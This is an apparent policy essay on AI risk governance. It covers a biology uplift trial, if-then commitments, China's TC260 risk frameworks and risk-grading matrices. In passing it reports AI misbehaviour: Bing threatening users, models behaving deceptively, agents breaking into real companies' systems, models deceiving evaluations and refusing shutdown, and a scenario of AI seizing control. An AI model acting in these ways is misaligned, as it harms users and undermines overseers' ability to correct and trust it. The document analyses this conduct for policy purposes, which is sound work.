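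| Chance that evidence arrives in time | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9 | 20 | Waiting |
| About 61% | 20 | 20 | Neither |
| 50% | 25.5 | 20 | Acting now |
| 0% | 50 | 20 | Acting now |

The likelihood and severity of the risk are the same in every row. Two officials can agree on both and still disagree about what to do, because one expects a warning and the other doesn't. The Report's grades of evidence describe what researchers knew at the time of writing and don't indicate how soon they will know more.

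The example simplifies by treating *p* and *q* as known, although Narayanan and Kapoor would reject any estimate of *p* for the most extreme harms. It also assumes that the evidence is decisive, with no false alarms, and that the protection works completely and costs the same later as now.

The result depends heavily on how effective the protection is assumed to be. If it prevents only half of the harm, acting now costs 20 plus 5% of 500, or 45. Waiting, with a 50% chance of timely evidence, costs 38 and becomes the better choice. With these numbers, acting now is cheaper only if the protection prevents more than about 78% of the harm. This supports the Report's concern about ineffective early measures.

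The cost of late protection matters much less here. If it rises from 20 to 100, as Collingridge might expect, the cost of waiting with a 50% chance of timely evidence rises only from 25.5 to 27.5, because most of that cost comes from cases where no protection is in place.

A government may also care about more than expected cost. Even with a 90% chance of timely evidence, waiting leaves a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000. If the country could not recover from such a loss, its government might reasonably pay 20 to avoid it.

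### A laboratory trial with late results

Real evidence is rarely as decisive as in the example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

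The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The 76 in the other group had the internet but no AI. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI was no help. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the low rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect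 that doubled the odds of success.

Some of the other results lean slightly towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They describe this benefit as modest. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

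The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do this work within eight weeks. It also makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, and shows that a model's high scores on biology tests do not guarantee useful help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than it would be in reality, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

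However, the trial is much weaker evidence about later models, because some of the obstacles may be temporary. In the cloning task, for example, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised models make fewer such errors. Novices may also get better at asking for help. Other obstacles, such as learning sterile technique by hand, may last longer. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

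The trial's results also arrived late. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, too late for the Report 2026, which covers evidence published before December 2025. An official who had waited for the trial would have received an uncertain answer about models that were at least six months old. The trial remains useful as a baseline, because other researchers can repeat its tasks with newer systems and see whether the gap between the groups grows. In summer 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents added direct evidence of harm outside the laboratory, but only after the harm had occurred.

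### Is a lack of evidence a reason to wait?

Politicians have used the lack of evidence as an argument against regulation. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the more limited argument that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. A larger group led by Bommasani took up the subject again in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025.

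Casper and colleagues object that the available evidence isn't a fair sample of the risks, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies publish what suits them. In February 2023, for instance, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks because nobody has studied them or a company has kept quiet about them.

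Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't settle whether AI policy should wait for more evidence, because the evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965, while the evidence on some AI risks is thin. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not list. According to a notice added later, several authors have unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

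In the more important part of their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

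The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Bommasani and his co-authors ask for strong evidence before highly committal policy, and Casper and colleagues mostly recommend policy that commits a government to very little. Casper and colleagues say the 2024 article even calls for incident reporting and monitoring, but doesn't specify what regulators should do about them. The two sides disagree largely about whether governments should compel companies to produce evidence. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Report.

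*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that evidence should include not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis based on technical methods and historical experience. Under that standard, a legislator could not dismiss a risk merely because it had not yet caused harm, but an alarming scenario without such analysis would not be enough to justify acting.

### Measures that produce evidence

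Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for producing evidence. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, have outsiders assess the risks, monitor how people use the systems after release and report substantial incidents. Governments could also protect employees who reveal violations. None of these measures requires a government to decide first which AI risk is most likely.

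The worked example shows roughly what such measures are worth. Suppose the ministry can pay for a monitoring programme that raises the chance of timely evidence from 50% to 90%. Its best choice without the programme is to act now at a cost of 20, but with the programme it can wait at an expected cost of 5.9. The programme is therefore worth buying at any price below 14.1, even though the risk has only a 5% chance of being real.

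Incident reports work well for harms that happen often, such as fraud, because officials can count cases and respond to a trend. They can also reveal near misses. But the first report of a biological attack could come after many people had died, so for that risk governments would need evidence gathered before a model's release, such as risk assessments by outsiders.

These measures also impose a burden, but Casper and colleagues consider it small compared with that of substantive rules, partly because major developers have already promised some of the same practices. Another reason they give for making documentation compulsory is that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a written warning can be used against them in court. A developer that volunteers information may therefore be worse off than one that does not. However, companies can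 fulfil a legal duty with long documents that reveal little, so someone in government has to be able to read them critically.

Casper and colleagues also compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that China had fully adopted three of the 15 measures: registration of models, labelling of AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. It had partly adopted six more, but required neither incident reporting nor monitoring reports after release. The European Union had fully adopted nine, including these two. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name China, the European Union and the United States among the jurisdictions that have called for and begun measures to produce evidence faster. They consider it too early to know how useful the new transparency and incident-reporting rules will be.

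### If-then commitments

A government or company can also decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears later. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises by developers to have particular safeguards ready once a model reaches a particular dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer has to delay releasing the model or even stop developing it. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that advice and store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

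Conditional commitments can appeal to people who disagree about how likely the danger is. Someone who expects the capability next year will see the commitment as urgent protection, while someone who doesn't expect it for decades will see it as a promise to run some tests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that such commitments need not slow AI development unless their conditions are met, apart from the cost of designing and running the tests. In 2024, Bommasani and his co-authors proposed a blueprint that matches possible conditions in society to policy responses. The AI publication Transformer noted its strong resemblance to conditional commitments.

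Evidence can still come late under if-then commitments, because someone has to find out whether the model has the capability. Karnofsky suggests experiments in which novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon. Hong and colleagues ran a similar trial, but it took eight weeks of laboratory work and almost six more months to appear in a paper. A company that wants to release a model next month will use quicker tests, such as questions about biology. Karnofsky's answer is to leave a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest the model is getting close to the dangerous capability.

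The Carnegie Endowment paper also acknowledges that the method suits sudden disasters that people can prevent, but is a poor fit for risks that build up through many small incidents, where watching and responding may work better. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is about to build a more capable model. Such a clause may be realistic, but it releases a company from its promise just when competition makes the promise most valuable.

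Another worry is that people will get used to the evidence. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models behave deceptively or pretend to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause. Nobody was bound by these conditions, and they were vague enough that a contrived laboratory test could have met them. Still, the example is a good reason to write precise conditions in advance, before the people who apply them get used to each new capability.

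Precise conditions also have to cover tests with unclear results. Bengio distinguishes between frameworks that require safeguards when there is new evidence of risk and those that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core sequence, but they could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success. Given this result, a developer who has to act only on evidence of risk could release the model without further safeguards, while a developer who has to demonstrate safety would not yet have done so.

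## Chinese official risk lists and the absence of likelihoods

A ministry applying the worked example to China's AI Safety Governance Framework could estimate the cost of many protective measures and would find some description of the possible losses, but almost nothing about *p*, the probability that a risk is real. TC260 names each risk, explains how it could arise and recommends measures against it. Since 2024, the committee has become much more specific about what could go wrong and what to do about it, but hardly more specific about how likely the risks are.

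### How an entry is built

TC260's Framework 1.0 sorts 26 risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from how people use it. Each class contains groups, such as "risks from data" or "cognitive risks", and each risk has a name and a few sentences on how the harm could occur. A separate chapter gives technical countermeasures under the same group headings.

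The entry on "improper content and poisoning in training data" is typical. TC260 explains that a model may produce harmful output if its training data include illegal or false material, and that attackers can tamper with the data and make the model less accurate. Under the matching heading, the committee recommends using truthful and diverse data from legitimate sources and filtering out bad data promptly. It does not say how often attackers poison training data. Among the 26 risks, the word "probability" appears only in this entry, in the phrase "probability distribution", meaning the numbers from which a model chooses its output.

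| Class | Group | Named risks | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | 2 |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | 6 |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | 4 |
| Application | Cyberspace | 5 | 2 |
| Application | Real world | 3 | 2 |
| Application | Cognitive | 2 | 3 |
| Application | Ethical | 3 | 2 |

TC260 lists measures for each group of risks, and some risks have no obvious measure of their own. For the five cyberspace risks, it recommends protecting models from tampering and ensuring that any sensitive data in their outputs complies with the law. Neither measure would do much to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks, which is one of the five risks. The closest measure, removing features that people might abuse, is listed under real-world risks.

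The number of measures is also a poor guide to how dangerous the committee considers a group. Data has the most, probably because China already regulated data in detail. Three of its six measures are largely instructions to developers to comply with other rules, such as those on personal information and export controls.

### "Can", "may" and "will"

The 26 entries in TC260's English version of Framework 1.0 contain these words for possibility and probability:

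| Word | Times used | Example |
|---|---|---|
| can | 23 | Generative AI "can cause hallucinations" |
| may | 8 | Staff "may input" internal data into a model |
| will | 2 | Flaws in a base model "will lead to" risks in models built on it |
| would | 1 | The gap between regions in access to AI "would be expanded" |
| should | 1 | "Should any anomalies arise", meaning "if any arise" |
| possibly, potentially | 1 each | Attacks "potentially leading to operational failures" |
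| likely, unlikely, or a percentage | 0 | |

TC260 uses "can" both for hallucinations and for AI helping a novice with a biological weapon. Anyone who regularly uses a chatbot has seen a hallucination, which is a false statement presented as fact, but researchers are still running laboratory trials to find out whether AI would give a novice much practical help with a biological weapon. A reader who knew nothing about the technology could not tell from the word "can" which of the two is an everyday problem.

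"Will" does not express a higher likelihood, since TC260 uses it for what follows once something has already gone wrong. For example, security flaws in a base model will spread to other models if they occur, but the entry gives no indication of how often they occur. The exact split between the verbs probably means little, because Chinese words such as *ke* (可), *keneng* (可能) and *hui* (会) each have several English translations. The absence of any word for a high or low probability is more informative.

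Some other wording comes closer to a ranking. TC260 writes of "significant risks" from backdoors in software tools and from interruptions to the supply of chips, and of "serious risks" from weapons. A significant risk of a chip shortage could mean that a shortage is fairly probable or that it would do great damage, and the entry does not specify which. The committee does single out one danger, though only in the chapter on countermeasures, where it uses the label "high-risk" twice in the technical measures, both times for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

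Several entries also give a direction of change. According to these entries, AI can make cyberattacks more efficient and lower the skill they require, and it can "greatly" reduce what a non-expert needs to know to make a weapon. These statements are more informative than saying only that AI "can" cause harm, but the climate panel would also require a rating of the evidence. None of TC260's 26 entries cites a study, a statistic or an incident.

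The committee acknowledges that the forms and impacts of AI risks, and "our perception" of them, are changing, and that the measures therefore need continual updating. But this caveat applies equally to all 26 risks, so it does not help a reader decide which entries to trust more.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks in Framework 1.0, in the group on ethics. Its position is probably not significant, because TC260 orders the entries by the source of the risk. The only indication of when the risk might arise is the phrase "in the future" in the entry's name. In one sentence, TC260 warns of "a risk of AI autonomously acquiring external resources", copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and attempting to seize control from humans.

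The sentence does not make clear whether these five things are steps in one process or separate dangers, and any estimate of likelihood would depend heavily on which is meant. If, for illustration, each had an independent 50% chance of happening, the probability of a disaster would be about 3% if it required all five and about 97% if any one were enough. Some of the five are also easier to study than others. Researchers can test whether a model can copy itself, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness.

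Framework 1.0's countermeasure for loss of control is much narrower than the risk. TC260's official text has only two technical measures against ethical risks. One addresses discrimination, and the other requires efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and public health. These controls could help a power company shut down a faulty system, but they do little about a model that escapes from its developer's laboratory. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China credited Framework 1.0 with "substantial treatment" of the risks from the most advanced AI. That fairly describes what the committee included, but the framework covers loss of control only briefly.

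Framework 2.0 has more specific measures. Sheehan and Singer quote its recommendation for "circuit breakers and one-click control" that people could use in "extreme situations". They also note that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control at the top and calls for people to keep final authority over decisions. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the document had brought existential risks into policy considerations. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the document's aims include protecting the long-term survival of humanity.

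These are strong words about severity. Extreme situations can be common in a badly run system, so although the phrase "extreme situations" could suggest that such events are rare, it doesn't establish that they are. An engineer can learn from the phrase when to use the switch, but not how often it will be needed.

By 2026, Chinese officials were also using "loss of control" for smaller and more frequent events. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a policy that the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape their test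 environments and attack outside systems. Agents under test had already broken into real companies' systems that summer.

A regulator could ask companies how many of their agents' tasks ended in an unauthorised action and publish a rate. No such count is possible for AI seizing control from humanity. A single likelihood for "loss of control" covering both would therefore be misleading, and TC260 would have to split the entry in two before giving likelihoods.

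### Knowledge about weapons

Framework 1.0's entry on weapons warns that AI can greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs. To counter this, TC260 recommends excluding sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, and tracing who ultimately uses an AI system and for what.

The word "greatly" is questionable, since AI gave novices no significant advantage on the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. But TC260 claims only that AI can have this effect, so the entry would stay the same whether the evidence for it grew stronger or weaker.

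In Framework 2.0, the committee now describes the danger as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons, and explains more about who might misuse AI and how. Sheehan and Singer quote its warning that extremists and terrorists "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" through retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up documents and uses them in its answer. They say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training an AI model inevitably gives it some knowledge with dangerous uses.

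Framework 2.0 changes the description of the risk more than the remedy. One measure that Sheehan and Singer quote from it, to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data in high-risk fields", is worded almost as it was in 2024. Removing such data from training helps if the danger comes from what a model has learned, but not if the system can look up the missing document when a user asks, which is the route the new entry describes. Other measures in the document may deal with retrieval, but a developer who followed only this one would leave a gap. An estimate of how much of the danger comes from training and how much from retrieval would show how large that gap is.

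### Jobs, and a claim without a "may"

TC260 added a third class of risks in Framework 2.0. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* calls them derivative risks, meaning the wider effects on society and the environment when many people use AI, such as job replacement, energy demand and threats to education. The committee also introduced five risk grades, from low to extremely serious.

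The Framework's wording on jobs became much more confident between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Framework 1.0 states that AI "may lead to tremendous changes" in production, with effects on views about employment. The passage that Sheehan and Singer quote from Framework 2.0 states, without a "may", that the value of labour "is diminished", resulting in "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The two national studies cited in the Report 2026 detected no such effect on overall employment.

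The committee may mean a future effect or one limited to certain kinds of work, and two foreign studies can't establish what is happening in China. But readers of the Report can see which studies the Report's claim depends on. The example also shows that a list without likelihoods can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. A reader used to treating each entry as a possibility could miss that this one is worded as a fact.

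### Real cases in Framework 3.0

Framework 3.0 keeps the basic format. The official notice, which Xinhua carried on 14 September 2026, describes the framework's core logic as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance, and says the committee has updated the classification. The notice quotes none of the entries, so it does not show whether the wording on loss of control or weapons has changed.

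In the China Daily commentary *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that Framework 3.0 pays closer attention to agents and to embodied AI, such as robots, because an agent's online actions can now directly affect the physical world. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, reports that agents and embodied AI are now separate items among the application risks.

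The same article describes an appendix on managing agents. Each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down any remaining processes. These instructions are more detailed than the emergency controls of 2024, and a company could follow them without any view on how likely a loss of control is.

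OhmyNews reports that Framework 3.0 came with specialist analysis of real cases, including models that deceived evaluations and refused orders to shut down. If TC260 put these cases in the risk entries, it added a kind of evidence that Framework 1.0 lacked. But the Korean sentence could instead refer to expert commentary published alongside the document. The claim is unconfirmed, since neither the official notice nor Wen's published remarks mention the cases. The article also presents the five risk grades as new in Framework 3.0, although they were already in Framework 2.0, so its account of what is new is not entirely reliable.

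Even if it is right, cases would not show how likely the risks are. A staged experiment in which a model refused to shut down shows that such behaviour is possible under those conditions. To estimate how often it happens, the committee would also need to know how many times models obeyed, and whether the experimenters had set up the situation to provoke a refusal. The cases would still be an improvement, because readers could look them up and judge how serious they were.

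The description "lists without likelihoods" therefore fits the risk entries of Framework 1.0, as long as it allows for statements about severity and direction. It also fits the quoted passages of Framework 2.0, although the five grades make the fit less clear. It is reasonable to expect that it fits Framework 3.0 too, because the format is unchanged.

### Why TC260 writes lists

The most practical reason for the format is probably that people who write standards need a list of problems to solve. In Framework 1.0, TC260 warned that users may not recognise AI-generated content "if not clearly labeled". It recommended labels as one of its technical measures and called for standards on both visible and hidden labels. Such standards were in force by October 2025. Nobody needed to estimate a probability, because unlabelled AI content was obviously common and labels are fairly cheap.

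The route is less direct for rarer dangers. On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on AI agent safety, as Outlook India also reports.

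However, the needs of standards writers explain why there is a list, but not why it lacks likelihoods. Rough estimates of likelihood would help in deciding which standard to write first. Engineers in many industries keep lists of risks with columns for probability and severity, and TC260 could have added such columns without changing anything else.

Another possible reason for leaving out likelihoods is that the committee wanted to assign duties. It opens the technical chapter of Framework 1.0 by saying that developers, service providers and users should prevent the risks, and a later chapter has separate guidelines for each. A duty to protect personal data applies however likely a leak is, and a company might use a low official estimate as an excuse to do less. But many of the technical measures do not specify who should carry them out. SESEC explains that in Framework 2.0, TC260 also reorganised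 its guidelines by stage in the life of an AI system instead of by who is responsible. That would be an odd change if the format was mainly meant to assign duties.

TC260 may also have left sector regulators to set priorities, since they are supposed to adapt its grading system. This is a good reason to omit likelihoods for many of the risks. A hallucination that is harmless in a computer game could kill someone if it occurred in a medical diagnosis, so no single estimate would suit both. Wen similarly argues, in discussing Framework 3.0, that the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks people identify as they innovate.

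The argument is weaker for loss of control and weapons. A health ministry can judge how often diagnostic software makes mistakes, but it has no special knowledge of whether a model might escape from its developer or help a terrorist. If TC260 gives no estimate for such risks, each sector's regulator will probably assume that another agency is responsible. TC260's Framework 1.0 does propose registering systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, which would put the most capable models under some central supervision, but it does not set the threshold.

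The last possible reason is political. To publish a ranking, the committee would have to state whether, for instance, false information that threatens "ideological security" is more or less urgent than a biological weapon. Ministries responsible for the lower-ranked risks might object, and foreign governments would read the ranking as a statement of Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer say a key open question is which of the nearly thirty risks in Framework 2.0 the Communist Party prioritizes. But there is no direct evidence that TC260 avoided a ranking on purpose, and its many members may have been unable to agree on one.

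Chinese experts do rank AI risks elsewhere. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, a study of the risks of large language models, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) criticise existing classifications as fragmented and sort the main types of risk into high, medium and low. The absence of likelihoods in the Frameworks is therefore not due to a lack of interest or methods among Chinese researchers.

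A shortage of data better explains the missing likelihoods for some risks, since the Report does not give a probability for loss of control either. Chinese institutions have begun to collect relevant measurements. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception and loss of control to its safety tests for AI models, according to AI Safety in China. Even without such results, TC260 could write "evidence limited" beside an entry, which would at least distinguish risks that nobody can estimate from those, like hallucinations, that developers routinely measure.

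In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about warnings from the US industry, he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and mentioned the updated risk classification in Framework 3.0. Like the official risk lists, his quoted remarks include no estimate of likelihood.

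Which of the listed risks China addresses with binding rules is a better guide to its priorities than the lists themselves. Sheehan and Singer found that these rules had been driven mainly by the desire to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as lesser concerns. The choice of what to regulate reflects what the party wants to prevent and what is easy to regulate, as well as how likely it thinks each harm is.

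## Risk grades, matrices and warning lines in Chinese documents

TC260 does not rank the risks on its list, but it has a scheme for ranking AI systems and their uses. As SESEC explains, Framework 1.0 contained only the general idea of grading AI systems. Framework 2.0 added three factors for judging the risk: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and its scale of use. A grader uses these to assign one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious risk. The aim is to match safety measures to the level, so that a film recommendation app doesn't have to meet the same requirements as software that runs a power station.

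Framework 3.0 seems to keep the five grades, since OhmyNews lists them among its contents, but it is unclear whether the committee changed the three factors. The details are moving into separate standards, which fits Sheehan and Singer's description of the framework as a "standards roadmap". In January 2026, TC260's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications. Its drafters include state information centres for health, education and transport and two of the largest state banks, which are well placed to judge how serious a failure would be in their own fields.

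On 15 July 2026, the secretariat issued a draft standard on classification and grading. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes it as setting out the steps for classifying AI applications. The draft is open for comment, so the committee can still change it, and it is not yet clear whether the final standard will include likelihood.

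### What the three factors measure

The factors behind the grades mainly describe how bad a failure could be and how many people it could reach, although the grades can sound like estimates of likelihood because people often call something "high risk" when they expect it to go wrong. The application scenario largely determines how serious a mistake would be. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, had already described Chinese practice in similar terms. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Governance Report* (2024) says that China classifies AI by application scenario and grades it by the degree of harm.

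Of the Framework's factors, scale is the closest to a measure of likelihood. If a model gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, a service with 1,000 conversations a day will have a case about every three years, and one with ten million a day will have about ten cases a day. But the factor covers only the number of users and leaves out how often the model gives dangerous advice, which is the part a developer can reduce.

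A higher level of intelligence could raise or lower the risk, because a more capable system can do more damage on its own but may also make fewer mistakes.

Grading systems by purpose, intelligence and number of users is practical because a regulator can find out on launch day what a product is for and roughly how many people will use it, whereas a failure rate takes tests or months of use to establish. The disadvantage is that a developer who makes a system ten times more reliable gets the same grade if those three things stay the same.

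### A tutoring chatbot and a laboratory agent

An invented example shows how this can affect a ranking. Suppose 20 million schoolchildren use a tutoring chatbot that can only answer questions, while a single chemistry laboratory uses an AI agent that plans experiments and runs them on robotic equipment, sometimes unattended overnight. SESEC mentions no formula for combining the three factors, so this example uses the average of their scores, each from 1 to 5.

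In the matrix used for comparison, likelihood is the chance that a particular harm occurs within a year: 1 means less than 1%, 2 means 1–10%, 3 means 10–50%, 4 means 50–90% and 5 means more than 90%. Severity also runs from 1 to 5.

| | Tutoring chatbot | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | 3 | 4 |
| Level of intelligence | 3 | 4 |
| Scale of use | 5 | 1 |
| **Average and grade** | **3.7, major risk** | **3.0, considerable risk** |
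| Harm considered | Pupils learn a wrong method and do worse in an exam | A toxic gas leak seriously injures a technician |
| Likelihood | 5 | 3 |
| Severity | 2 | 4 |
| **Likelihood × severity** | **10** | **12** |

The chatbot ranks first under the Framework's factors because so many children use it, while the agent ranks first in the matrix. If the laboratory installs a gas sensor that stops the equipment, and tests show the chance of an injury has fallen below 1%, the agent's matrix score drops from 12 to 4, well below the chatbot's. Its grade under the Framework does not change, because the laboratory still uses the same agent for the same work.

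Neither ranking is very stable. If scale counted for 20% of the grade and the other two factors for 40% each, the two systems would tie at 3.4. The matrix ranking depends on which harm the grader considers. With 20 million users, the chatbot might also give dangerous advice to a pupil in a mental health crisis, who then dies. If that has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 5, the chatbot scores 15 and comes first again. Multiplying the scores also treats the death as only two and a half times as bad as a poor exam result, which few parents would accept.

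An inspector who had time to consult only the matrix or the Framework's grade would learn more from the matrix, because it names a specific accident and gives a likelihood that the inspector can check. The grade would be more useful for deciding which products to register.

### Likelihood in the modified DREAD score

Some Chinese researchers include likelihood in their risk grades. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of language models into high, medium and low, using a matrix they developed for *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*. They argue that grading by a single dimension can miss important risks. Their method adapts DREAD, a system that scores damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 9.

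| Factor | Part of the score | Above 7 | 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 60% of impact | Severe, irreversible or widespread harm | Slight, local or easily repaired harm |
| Affected users | 40% of impact | Most users, or a key group | Isolated individuals |
| Reproducibility | 40% of probability | Happens again reliably and easily | Hard to reproduce reliably |
| Exploitability | 40% of probability | Any ordinary user can trigger it | Takes expert skill or large resources |
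| Discoverability | 20% of probability | Shows up in normal use | Well hidden from ordinary checks |

A panel of experts set these weights by comparing the factors in pairs. For instance, the panel judged damage to be one and a half times as important as the number of affected users. The two weighted scores then determine the grade:

| | Frequent (above 7) | Possible (above 3, up to 7) | Occasional (3 or less) |
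|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe impact (above 7)** | High | High | Medium |
| **Moderate impact (above 3, up to 7)** | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Slight impact (3 or less)** | Low | Low | Low |

Jia and colleagues demonstrate the method on a published study of a search engine's chatbot, which answered ten questions about each of the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that some could lead to serious harm or death. Jia and colleagues gave damage and affected users the maximum score of 9, so the impact is also 9. They scored reproducibility at 7, exploitability at 8 and discoverability at 6, which gives:

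0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

A severe impact with a "frequent" probability makes this a high risk.

The 7.2 measures how easily the chatbot can give a dangerous answer. It is not a probability in the usual sense, and it does not include how often patients follow such an answer and come to harm. Jia and colleagues first describe the potentially lethal answers as 22% of all answers (110 answers) and later as 22% of the wrong ones (about 51). The difference would matter for an estimate of how often patients are harmed, but it does not affect the grade because none of the five factors uses this percentage.

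Likelihood also has little effect on the grade. In every row of the matrix, "frequent" and "possible" lead to the same grade, so a risk moves down a grade only if its probability score is 3 or less. Many risks cannot score that low. If any ordinary user can trigger a problem, exploitability contributes more than 2.8 points and the lowest possible scores for the other two factors bring the total above 3.4, so the risk can never count as "occasional", however rarely it causes harm.

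The method can also underrate accidents that hurt one person at a time. If the laboratory agent killed a technician, damage would score 9 and affected users perhaps 1, giving an impact of 5.8. The risk could then be medium at most under the matrix, even if such accidents happened every month.

Discoverability is the most doubtful factor. It makes sense for attacks, because criminals are more likely to exploit a weakness that is easy to find. But when medical advice is wrong, discoverability probably makes harm less likely, because a patient who can't spot the mistake is more likely to act on it. The method still gives a well-hidden mistake a lower probability.

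Jia and colleagues support the classification with 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, including 143 from China and 210 from the United States. Six language models analysed each case, and human experts reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. In a trial with 100 cases, a standard measure of agreement was 0.89 with this procedure, compared with 0.74 for purely human labelling. That is a good result for consistency, but if all six models made the same mistake, the experts would not have reviewed the case.

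Jia and colleagues do not use these cases to calculate frequencies either. They judge that risks from inside a model, such as hallucinations, are generally frequent and less harmful, and that attacks from outside are rarer and more harmful. Yet their collection contains slightly more attacks (268) than internal problems (255). This doesn't disprove their judgement, since researchers and journalists may be more likely to write up an attack than an everyday hallucination.

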